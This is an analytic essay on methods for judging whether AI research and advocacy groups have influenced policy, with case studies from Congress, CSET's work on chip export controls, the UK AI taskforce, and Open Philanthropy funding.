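The claim has gone from unlikely to probable, then down to just under an even chance. The 0.5 depends on her already knowing that the wording is in the law. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, stress that each estimate has to take account of all the evidence already counted. If it does, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final answer.

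The likelihoods are guesses, and the final probability is sensitive to them. If the wording was fairly common and the investigator should have written 0.2 instead of 0.05, the final probability falls to 0.13. If the wording was so unusual that the right number was 0.02, it rises to 0.6. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning documents and interviews into exact probabilities, and that numbers may make a vague judgment look precise. They think this danger is greatest when the evidence points in different directions, as it does here.

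Fairfield and Charman recommend comparing a claim of influence with each named rival explanation in turn, because asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false lumps all the rivals together. Finding a think tank's wording in a law, for example, would be unsurprising if the real source was a trade association that had copied the think tank's draft, but very surprising if it was an official who had never seen the draft. Fairfield had studied why Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005, and she credited the president's public appeal about inequality during an election. Government sources told her that the right had blocked the same measure on every earlier occasion. Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence about a thousand times likelier under her explanation than if Chile's consensual institutions had produced the reform, because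 the institutions had not changed. They judged it only about twice as likely under her explanation as under a third, that the right's wealthy supporters now had less at stake.

Fairfield and Charman treat testimony as evidence that a particular person said something, and ask how likely that person was to say it under each possible explanation. This is especially useful for testing claims of influence. For example, an unnamed source told Axios that Sacks had kept the June order voluntary. A friend of Sacks would probably say so whether or not it was true, so the remark would be almost no evidence if it came from a friend. It would be stronger evidence from someone who resented his role. Two similar press stories may also count as little more than one if both reporters talked to the same person.

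Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, argues that the method as currently practised introduces more bias than it corrects. *Understanding Bayesianism* replies that her doubts rest partly on a different understanding of how the analysis works. Bennett's *A Seminal Achievement* (2022) defends the method on the grounds that researchers already make these judgments when they explain a case, and that writing them down opens them to criticism. This seems right for disputes about a group's influence. Two people who disagree about the invented clause can discover that they disagree about how unusual its wording was, which they can look up. The final figure of 0.375 deserves much less trust.

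### Comparing texts and counting citations

Text comparison searches thousands of documents for shared wording. A researcher collects an interest group's model bills and the bills that legislatures have considered, then uses a program to find matching passages. *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective* (2025) describes a study of American state bills that calculated how often different political groups' model bills became law in each state. Language models can now do much of the searching, as *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes, so running the same search on AI bills should soon take little work.

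The result depends on what counts as a match. The study of school guidance counted identical strings of five, eight and ten words, and separately looked for sentences with nearly the same meaning. Short strings pick up stock phrases, and long ones miss passages that have been lightly edited. The study's counts don't show who copied whom, so an investigator also needs publication dates, and even these can mislead when a group has circulated a draft privately. Two documents may also have drawn on the same earlier document, which nobody has collected.

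Leahey argues in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* for tracking each instruction about what somebody must or may not do, which is often better than comparing whole documents. The cut from 90 days to 30 between the two versions of the June order would have barely affected a similarity score. Text comparison also misses deleted clauses and ideas that reach the law in somebody else's words.

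Citation databases record when policy documents refer to research. The largest is Overton, which launched in 2019. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found scholarly references in 7.7% of about 17.5 million Overton documents. Overton defines a policy document broadly and includes the publications of 1,244 think tanks, so a researcher's "policy citations" may come from other researchers outside government.

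Citation databases such as Overton can miss the work of outside AI groups in particular. Overton identifies scholarly references by looking up their DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles, and references to policy papers by matching them with documents in its own index. It would not count a testing group's web report that has no DOI and is not in the index, even if a minister's speech relied on it.

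A citation is also weak evidence of how an official used the research. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes a study of 885 policy documents in which roughly a third of the mentions of scholarship summarised findings and another third supported policy claims. A mention that supports a claim may be symbolic, added to defend a decision already made. American agencies also have a legal motive to cite public comments, since a rule is easier to defend in court if the agency has answered its critics. An analysis cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

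Tran and colleagues collected the sources cited in 2,664 comments to the federal government on AI. This measures what research reached officials, but not what they used. Over half of organisations' citations of their own work came from 38 commenters. An organisation can therefore put a lot of its research into the official record without anyone in government having read it.

### Comparing wishes with outcomes

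Preference attainment measures how close a decision came to what a group wanted, without examining the process behind it. In one version Dür describes, a group's influence is the distance between its ideal and the government's starting position, minus the distance between its ideal and the final position. A positive number means the government moved towards the group.

The June order shows how this can go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a company wanted no government access before release and a safety group wanted 180 days. The draft set 90 days and the order set 30. The company went from 90 days away from its ideal to 30, so it scores 60. The safety group went from 90 days away to 150, so it scores minus 60. But if officials would have cut the window to nothing without the safety group, the group secured 30 days. The formula uses the draft in place of what would have happened without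 the group, and the two can be very different.

A related method compares actors in pairs and gives the higher rank to the one whose position was closer to the final decision. Its inventors applied it to the 1992 climate convention, and it rated the United States much less influential than the European Union or Japan, and only slightly more influential than the oil-exporting countries. Dür suspects that the method underrates actors with extreme positions, no matter how far they moved the result.

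Preference attainment can detect influence that worked in secret, and a researcher can apply it to dozens of decisions, so some of the errors should cancel out. But it cannot easily separate a group's influence from luck or from the influence of allies who wanted the same thing. It also counts every issue equally unless the researcher adjusts for importance. A group that wins one request in five looks weak, even if the one it won was the compute threshold that decides which developers the law covers.

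In a reputation survey, researchers ask people who was influential. These surveys are fairly simple to run, and the answers can reflect the combined influence of private calls, campaigns and appointments. But they measure perceptions. Dür found that campaigners and business lobbyists on European trade policy each complained of the other's power. Experts who respond may also repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful.

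Interviews about a particular decision give more detail than surveys, and the researcher can press for it. But interviewees, like survey respondents, may answer strategically, and researchers tend to interview whoever is available. Dür recommends combining methods, since process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. One method compares a group's view of its own influence with the views of other key players and with the researcher's analysis. Dür admits that there is no agreed way to reconcile methods whose results differ.

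### Contribution analysis and randomised trials

Contribution analysis comes from programme evaluation. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, set it out in 2001 for cases where a programme is one cause among many and an experiment is impossible. The evaluator writes down how the programme is supposed to produce its result, gathers evidence for each link, considers other influences, and drafts an account of what the programme contributed. The evaluator then looks for the weakest parts of the account and collects more evidence for them.

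This method suits the long, shared campaigns that AI groups mostly take part in, because nobody has to claim sole credit. It can show that a group plausibly contributed, but it gives little indication of how much. It also starts from the group's own account of how it works, which an evaluator paid by the group may test more gently than the alternative explanations.

Randomised trials can measure the size of an effect. Researchers choose at random which officials receive a briefing or a summary of the evidence, then compare their decisions with those of the other officials, as economists have done with Brazilian mayors. Because the choice is random, the two groups should not differ systematically in their views or in the pressures on them. Process tracing, by contrast, can explain how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect, according to *Process tracing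 with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development.

A trial needs many officials who face similar decisions. It could work with state legislators or school districts writing AI rules, but not with an executive order, which only the president can sign. Officials who receive the briefing may pass it on to those who do not, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. The group also has to withhold its evidence from some of the people it most wants to persuade. A trial of one briefing would miss most of the influence Weiss described, in which many studies slowly change how officials see a problem.

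### A checklist for claimed successes

When a research group, or one of its opponents, says that the group changed a policy, a reader can ask the following.

1. What exactly changed? "Shaped the debate" is almost impossible to test. A claim about a particular clause, number or date can fail.
2. What did the official text say before the group got involved? If the provision was already there, the claim is wrong or needs an earlier date.
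3. Who else wanted it, and were they strong enough to get it alone? If several groups asked together, only their joint effect may be measurable.
4. What would the witness have said if the claim were false? A rival who reluctantly credits the group is a much better witness than the group's director or a politician who wants to discredit the policy.
5. Did the group write down its aim in advance? Without a dated statement, a group can look through a finished law for anything it once recommended and call it a success.
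6. How many of the group's other proposals failed? One adopted recommendation out of three suggests something different from one out of two hundred.
7. Did the provision survive into practice? Officials can weaken a clause through guidance or leave it unenforced, and they may keep the details secret, as they have with the framework under the June order.
8. Would the decision have come anyway, and how much later? A group that gets a law passed in 2025 that would otherwise have passed in 2027 deserves credit for two years of the law, not for the whole of it. Two years can matter greatly if dangerous models arrive in between, or if other states copy the early law before they settle on something weaker. The same reasoning applies to delay. The calls in May 2026 probably delayed the order only briefly, but the shorter window will last as long as the order does.

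## Published research and briefings to officials

Most outside research reaches government as a document. A group publishes a paper, shortens it to a one- or two-page memo, emails the memo to the staff of an official or legislator, and offers to explain it in person. In the US Congress, the reader is usually a legislative assistant, who handles several subjects for one member and decides what the member needs to hear about each.

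For emailed research to have an effect, an official's assistant has to open it, believe it and find a use for it. Assistants rarely have the training to check the research, so they judge it by what they know of the sender. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which over half of state legislators valued research highly but fewer than a quarter said they could get good research. It also cites evidence that lawmakers trust university research more than work from think tanks and advocacy groups, which is a disadvantage for AI groups that both study the technology and advocate for laws.

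Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) found that congressional offices mostly use science to support positions they already hold, and less often to write new policy. Their study, *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, looked at scientists and engineers who spend a year as fellows in members' offices, along with the staff they work beside. A finding that supports a member's existing bill can therefore become popular in her office without changing the bill, though it may still help her win over colleagues.

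### Whose work officials cite

Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced references between government bodies, 231 think tanks and intergovernmental organisations. They used about 2 million American policy documents published between 1998 and 2021, taken from the citation database Overton. They counted a document as science-based if it cited at least one scientific publication, which is a lenient standard.

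Government bodies in the data cited 81,163 policy documents. The documents that cited no science came mostly from other government bodies. Those that cited science came from think tanks more often than from any other kind of organisation, especially among the documents that Congress cited. This shows that think tanks do much of the work of turning journal articles into documents a committee can use. It doesn't show that officials prefer think tanks to universities, because the comparison leaves out academic papers that officials cited directly.

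Congressional committees, which produced about 40% of the government documents, cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did. The shift was larger in the House than in the Senate. A group with a partisan reputation can therefore lose its audience after an election even if its work hasn't changed.

The parties rarely cite the same science. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, found that only 5 to 6% of the papers cited in congressional and think tank documents were cited by both sides, less than half of what they would expect if party made no difference. They also compared minimum wage reports from a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank. Of the 62 papers cited, only one appeared in both reports.

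Some of these citations probably come from people outside Congress. The committee documents that Furnas and colleagues studied are largely hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements, and Kim and colleagues drew on the same database. If a think tank's expert mentions her employer's report while testifying, that may count as a congressional citation. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses, so its choices may explain part of the partisan pattern.

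A citation is weak evidence of influence, because a committee may add one to defend a view it already holds. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the citation network and misses influence through private briefings, lobbying, press coverage and people changing jobs. They recorded who cited whom, but did not check whether the citing document represented the research fairly.

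Their data end on 13 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared and before METR, Apollo Research or Epoch AI existed, so the results describe the system those groups later entered. Left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks cited organisations without a clear ideology, such as RAND, more often when they drew on science. This is a correlation, and less divisive subjects may simply attract more science, but it gives AI groups some reason to avoid aligning with either side.

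### Trials with legislators

A few teams have run randomised trials that can show what would have happened without the research, which citation data can't. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports one such trial with the US Congress, on policy for children and families.

The trial included 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Project staff asked each office in the programme what it was working on and what evidence it needed. They trained researchers in the relevant fields, matched a team to the office and set up meetings, which could lead to a fact sheet, testimony or comments on a draft bill. The control offices received publicly available research materials but were not matched with researchers.

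Crowley and colleagues found that, in the six months after the programme began, the share of offices introducing a bill containing research language was 23% higher in the programme group than in the control group. This figure compares offices, not bills. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill. Together they introduced 405 of these bills, 108 of which contained research language. Research language included calls for new studies as well as references to existing findings, so a bill could count as a success without relying on any research.

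The researchers also surveyed staff and found that those in participating offices valued research 7% more highly as a way to understand an issue. They did not value it more as a direct basis for policy or as support for a position. This agrees with Weiss's view that research mostly works by changing how people see a problem. But the team that designed the programme also ran the test, and they measured bills at introduction, when most have little chance of becoming law.

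*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023), an essay by Crowley and Scott in *Issues in Science and Technology*, mentions a review of thirty years of federal behavioural health bills. Bills that explicitly referred to scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law. Referring to evidence may have helped, but a committed sponsor with experienced staff is more likely both to cite research and to get a bill passed.

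The same group at Penn State tried a cheaper method on state legislators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the SCOPE (SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement) trial, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned about three-quarters of 4,050 legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails over roughly a year, and the rest to receive none. Each email linked to a short fact sheet and came from a researcher the legislator could reply to directly.

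Legislators who got the emails wrote an estimated 24% more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19. The absolute difference was small, with an average of 1.59 such posts in sixteen months against 1.36 in the control group. About 70% of legislators in the study had none. The researchers searched for phrases such as "data shows" and did not check whether the posts were accurate or how legislators voted, but the paper cites an earlier trial in which legislators who received a nonpartisan technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support it.

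*Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) describes a trial of emails to legislators about behavioural health. Adding economic evidence about the legislator's own state led more Democrats to open the emails, but not more Republicans.

The trial closest to AI safety was about AI policy in general. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave factual information with a fact sheet, or only described the think tank. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with emails that only described the think tank, and factual information did about as well.

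Engagement here meant clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were more likely to engage, as were those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures most in need of information may therefore be the hardest to reach. They ran the trial before chatbots made AI a constant news subject, so an email about AI probably has more competition now.

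### A policy that mayors adopted

The best evidence that information alone can change a policy comes from Brazil, where mayors have wide powers over local government. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that together covered 2,150 municipalities. In one, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for the result of a real evaluation.

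On average, officials gave up tickets worth about $36 to learn a study's result. Those who learned it moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the study was larger, though about a quarter did not change their estimates. The researchers found little sign that officials interpreted the evidence to fit what they already thought.

The other experiment tested whether such changes of mind lead to action. At a national convention, the researchers randomly invited some of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, which several trials had found effective. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of control municipalities were using reminder letters, and attending raised the probability of using them by 10 percentage points. Since most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation itself must have raised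 adoption by only about four points.

The letters were cheap and simple, and the invitation came from a municipal confederation that the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues warn that a local think tank might get a different reception. They also acknowledge that a plain recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. If so, the session succeeded because a trusted source suggested a good idea, and the quality of the research hardly mattered.

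### Evidence that officials left unused

Evidence from American cities gives some support to that suspicion. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that city departments had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioral Insights Team, an organisation that tests small changes in how governments communicate. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter. In 2021 the researchers asked each department whether it had used the tested version since the trial.

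Departments had adopted 27% of the tested changes. They adopted 30% of those that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had no effect or a harmful one, a gap that chance could easily explain. A panel of 118 experts had expected 47% and 11%. Departments were more likely to adopt a change if they were already sending the letter before the trial. They kept 14 of 21 changes to existing communications but only 6 of 52 new communications.

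DellaVigna and colleagues blame inertia. An existing letter goes out every year, while somebody has to remember a new one and add it to the routine. Cost does not seem to be the reason, since they found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. The departments had helped design the trials, had evidence about their own residents and faced no political fight, yet the changes they adopted achieved only a third of the possible gain from adopting every change that worked.

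### What carries over to AI

AI research groups will probably find it easier to get officials' attention than to get them to act. Schiff and Schiff's trial suggests that legislators will read about AI, and the congressional trial suggests that a researcher who is well matched to an office can change how it thinks about a subject. Both effects might be stronger for AI than for child welfare, because fewer offices have settled views on AI. Neither trial gives much reason to expect legislators to change their votes.

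The Brazilian result is much harder to transfer to AI policy. Several trials had tested reminder letters, but nobody can run a randomised trial of licensing for frontier models, and experts disagree about the danger a licence would address. A mayor could also order the letters without much opposition, while binding AI rules impose costs on some of the world's richest companies, which can pay for their own lobbying and research.

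The mayor is more like a president signing an executive order than a member of Congress, who needs a majority in both chambers. But the calls that stopped the May 2026 signing show that a few well-placed opponents can also sway a decision made by one person.

The most practical lesson may come from the city trials. If officials find it easier to change a routine than to start one, a group that wants AI incidents reported might do better to ask an agency to add a question to an existing form than to ask for a new agency. This is a guess, because revising a letter is very different from regulating an industry. Changes that fit existing routines may also be too small to address the danger the group has in mind.

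### The Harvard study and the Nunn–Lugar Act

In late 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, had visited Moscow after the failed coup that August and come home convinced that America should help secure them. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed funding humanitarian aid and the transport, storage and dismantling of the weapons. Senators saw the proposal as foreign aid, the White House gave it little support, and some senators told Nunn they could not defend it in a one-minute sound bite. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it in mid-November.

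Six days later, on 19 November, Ashton Carter of Harvard briefed Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar on *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a new study by him and his colleagues. It explained how Soviet control of nuclear weapons could break down and what the United States could do about it. David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation, the foundation that had paid for the research, arranged the meeting. Carter stayed afterward to draft a bill with the senators' aides, and on 21 November he repeated the briefing for sixteen senators over breakfast.

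The Senate passed the measure by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in December. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly. By 2009 the programme had helped to dismantle 7,514 warheads.

The failed proposal is weaker evidence of the briefing's influence than it first appears. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a review of what foundations contributed to the law, finds the comparison between the two attempts incomplete because other things also changed. Lugar's support made the effort bipartisan. Soviet officials and analysts came to Washington and told senators about the danger in person, and a dissertation that Soskis summarises credits these visitors, more than anyone else, with creating the sense of crisis.

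Carter's briefing seems to have changed votes by giving senators a detailed reason to see the money as protection for Americans. Several who had opposed the earlier, failed proposal switched sides. That proposal already included many of the same provisions, and Nunn's and Lugar's aides were working on a similar plan when Carter arrived, so the study was not the source of the basic idea. The testimony comes from participants and the foundation that funded the work, all of whom have reason to tell a flattering story, but the senators could have kept the credit for themselves.

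Soskis concludes that Nunn might have got a similar law passed without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Congress was days from its winter recess, so if the bill had failed in November, it would have had to wait until 1992, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. The study therefore probably sped up the law by some months, at a time when unguarded weapons could have gone missing.

The quick progress in those two weeks depended on years of earlier work. Carnegie had run a programme on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and Nunn and Lugar had often met Carter and his colleague William Perry at meetings it sponsored, so the senators already knew him. They also already wanted a bill, so Carter was answering a question they had asked. AI groups can spend years building similar relationships, but their evidence is more open to dispute, whereas nobody disputed that the warheads existed.

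### Briefing Congress on AI

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington advocacy group, wanted Congress to license the most powerful AI systems and have independent auditors evaluate them. It tried to do for AI roughly what Carter had done for loose nuclear weapons, but with far less time from each listener. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, estimated that the average congressional staffer might have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. By that estimate, a single half-hour meeting would take up all of that time. Green-Lowe had an interest in showing how much work advocates had to do, and the figure has probably risen since.

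In two years CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. It also gave eight briefings to a total of more than 150 staffers, on subjects from cybersecurity to education. It brought safety researchers to Washington to demonstrate AI risks to members and their aides. Its former staff say three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, including one that expanded the powers of a safety office and one that protected the financial independence of safety officials. Three offices quoted the group in press releases.

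The edits are the best evidence of influence, because anyone with the earlier and later drafts could check them. But an improved bill has no effect until Congress passes it. The press releases show that offices found CAIP's endorsement useful, which is symbolic use. The staff also report that Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom CAIP had endorsed, wrote to AI company heads about their security commitments in language that echoed CAIP's candidate survey. The similarity is good evidence only if the wording was unusual.

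CAIP ran out of money and closed in 2025. Its former staff partly blame themselves, for hiring too fast and putting people in the wrong jobs, and partly blame funders, who worried that advocacy could make AI safety a partisan cause or lock in bad rules. They estimate that the field employs at least three governance researchers for every advocate, and argue that ideas do not reach Congress unless someone takes them there. They also say they don't really know whether their work had any impact, which is more believable than claims of success would have been, especially since they were urging readers to fund a successor.

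The draft Senate bill of September 2026, which would let the federal government stop unsafe AI releases, came after CAIP had closed. Staff whom CAIP had briefed may have contributed to the draft, other groups may have taken over its work, or senators may have responded to the news about AI hacking. Neither CAIP's meetings nor its closure shows which explanation is right.

Members of Congress also hear from experts directly. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Dave Min's website, describes a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026 with company executives, academics and policy experts. Members raised a range of concerns, including federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, AI-made pornography, energy use, and models that might refuse military orders. Representative Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked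 whether the country might be engineering its own destruction.

The panelists gave him different answers. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone but wanted serious federal funding for safety research. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress neglected national security. A member could find support in what they said for safety spending, faster development or both, and the format did not require the experts to settle their differences before they spoke.

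Many of the members were worried about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Their alarm came at least partly from the company's own announcement of the danger. Outside researchers could explain what the model's abilities meant and suggest what to do, but they had not needed to persuade anyone that the subject was urgent.

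## Staff who move into government, and who pays for them

Outside researchers can brief a congressional office, but the office's own staff decide what goes into the bill, so some research groups try to get their people onto the staff. Haas thought an expert community's influence lasted when its members took government posts. In American AI policy, several organisations now train people for such posts, and some of these organisations receive money from the same foundation.

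### From research group to government office

The move into government usually starts with training. GovAI ran a fellowship in Washington from June to August 2026. According to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), participants got a research project under an expert's guidance, contacts in the field and a better professional profile. A few months of this can make an engineer or a lawyer someone an agency might hire for AI work.

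In the simplest arrangement, the government appoints someone and pays their salary. Under a fellowship, an outside organisation pays someone to work in an agency or a congressional office for a limited time, often a year. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science both fund technical fellows in Congress. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) also lets a university or nonprofit lend an employee to a federal agency while keeping them on its own payroll. The agency may reimburse the lender or leave it to bear the cost.

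The best-known AI scheme is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022. In the Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that the three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on two congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET.

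A fellow can see a draft while it is still easy to change, and colleagues without technical training will ask her what a clause would do. When she can't answer, she knows which researchers to call. She already shares many of the assumptions of the group that trained her about which problems matter, so the group does not have to give her instructions. Some fellows stay on, as when the Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time.

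A fellow's power is still limited. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the three, told Bordelon that its fellow always worked under senior aides. Akerlof and colleagues found that offices mostly use science to back positions they already hold, so a fellow may improve an office's arguments without changing its vote.

Congress also has few technical experts of its own. It lost its in-house technology office in 1995 under Speaker Newt Gingrich, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding it. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told Bordelon that he would prefer permanent government experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower the staff. The shortage matters when judging a fellow's influence, because without the fellow an office might have had nobody on the subject, or relied on a company's lobbyist.

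### CSET and the chip controls

Critics most often cite a case involving advanced computer chips. CSET opened at Georgetown in 2019 with Jason Matheny, a former intelligence research official, as its founding director. Its researchers studied how companies make the chips that train AI models and where China depended on foreign suppliers.

In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET brief published in January 2021, Saif Khan proposed that the United States and its allies keep China dependent on imported advanced chips. China was spending heavily to make these chips at home, but its factories needed machines, materials and design software that only the United States and a few allies could supply. If those countries refused to sell the most advanced machines, China would have to keep importing finished chips, and the allies could decide who got them. Khan advised them to block chip sales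 for uses such as military AI and surveillance, and to allow most sales for peaceful commercial purposes.

Matheny joined the White House in March 2021 and held senior technology and security posts there until June 2022. Khan moved to the National Security Council in April 2021. Matheny also brought in Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, on an IPA loan. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes papers, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month. So CSET's donors did not pay for his time in the White House, at least under this arrangement.

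On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced broad controls on chip exports to China. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) describes a ban on supplying anyone in China with the most advanced graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work. The ban also covered chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. Other provisions restricted chipmaking machines and stopped Americans from helping with certain work in Chinese chip factories.

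The rule and the CSET brief can be compared point by point.

| Subject | Khan's advice, January 2021 | The rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Refuse to sell the most advanced | Blocks American machines for advanced chips |
| Finished AI chips | Allow most commercial sales | Bans the best chips for every buyer in China |
| Foreign chips made with American technology | Control them, as one option | Covers them |
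| Allies | Act together | The United States acts first and negotiates later |

The restrictions on machines fit the brief well, but the ban on finished chips goes against it, since Khan wanted China to keep buying most of them. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* also advised working with the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment, but officials were still negotiating with both countries after the rule came out. Khan and his colleagues may have changed their minds once in government, perhaps because they doubted that anyone could tell a civilian buyer from a military one. Or other people may have made those choices.

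### Other explanations for the chip rule

Washington was restricting Chinese technology companies before any of the CSET staff arrived. The first Trump administration had imposed controls on the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, and *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggests that Beijing saw those controls as an attempt to contain China. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* describes the 2022 rule as mostly a combination of legal tools that officials had used separately. Career staff in the Commerce Department knew those tools without needing a think tank to explain them.

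More senior officials also wanted the controls. A photo caption in Ambrose (2022), *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, calls Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, an architect of the policy. The Washington Examiner quotes the news site Semafor calling Buchanan "one of the key architects". Journalists use "architect" freely, and the word doesn't show who proposed which clause. Rhodium Group's *Running Target* describes a White House preparing broad technology controls on China in 2022, including controls on chips. According to JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*, the Commerce Department's Alan Estevez said that national security had required the United States to act before its allies did.

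The timing also casts some doubt on the claim that the CSET network wrote the policy, because Matheny left four months before the rule came out, though officials had probably been drafting it for some time. Buchanan's field at CSET was cybersecurity. Khan seems more likely to have brought CSET's ideas on chips into government, because he had written them down and then joined the council that coordinated security policy. Most of the press coverage leaves him out.

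The Washington Examiner points out that Anthropic supported the controls and that CSET's main donor had invested in Anthropic. But in April 2020, before Anthropic existed, Khan and his co-author Carrick Flynn had already argued for keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Anthropic did not write to the Trump administration in favour of the controls until 2025. So its interests cannot explain why CSET took up the idea, although they may explain why the company later defended it.

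The United States would probably have tightened its export controls without CSET, since officials in both parties wanted to keep China behind. CSET's former staff more plausibly affected the design of the controls, particularly their focus on machines that China could not replace. Dated drafts of the rule showing who added which restriction would be much better evidence of this influence than the hiring papers.

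Biden's last version of the controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). The Trump administration rescinded it in 2025, which seems to be what the Washington Examiner means by the end of "the rule restricting chip exports". The 2022 controls remained in place, but Trump loosened them in 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip that his own officials had briefly blocked, and then the more powerful H200. Selling more chips while withholding chipmaking machines is closer to Khan's original advice than the 2022 rule was, though Trump's officials could have reached that policy without reading his brief.

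### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government in Britain appointed an outsider, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce. That April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for AI companies to slow their race towards what he called "God-like AI". He had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, and agreed to steps to manage the conflict of interest.

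The government announced the taskforce and its £100 million budget two months before appointing Hogarth, so he was not responsible for its creation. Sunak had also met the heads of leading AI companies and announced a global safety summit before the appointment. The government may therefore have chosen Hogarth because it was already worried about AI.

Hogarth's influence on the taskforce's work is more plausible. The original announcement emphasised British AI capability and uses in public services, such as health care. Under Hogarth, the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, recruited academic researchers and concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined its advisory board, and it worked with ARC Evals, the testing group that became METR. In November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

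Bordelon wrote in October 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. This somewhat overstates their power, because Britain's AI taskforce tested models and had no authority to regulate them. But a taskforce chair with a budget can hire people and choose their projects, while a congressional fellow has to persuade an aide.

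### Where the money comes from

Much of the money for these American careers came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is closely associated with effective altruism, and for years it has funded work on how to prevent AI catastrophes. The information on the grants below comes from Bordelon's article and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a record published by the couple's foundation, Good Ventures.

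| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30m | Safety work |
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55m | Founding the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42m | Further support |
| First Horizon fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3m | Salaries and related costs |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2m | General grant |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5m | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10m | Biosecurity |
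| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5m | Several projects chosen by its chief executive |

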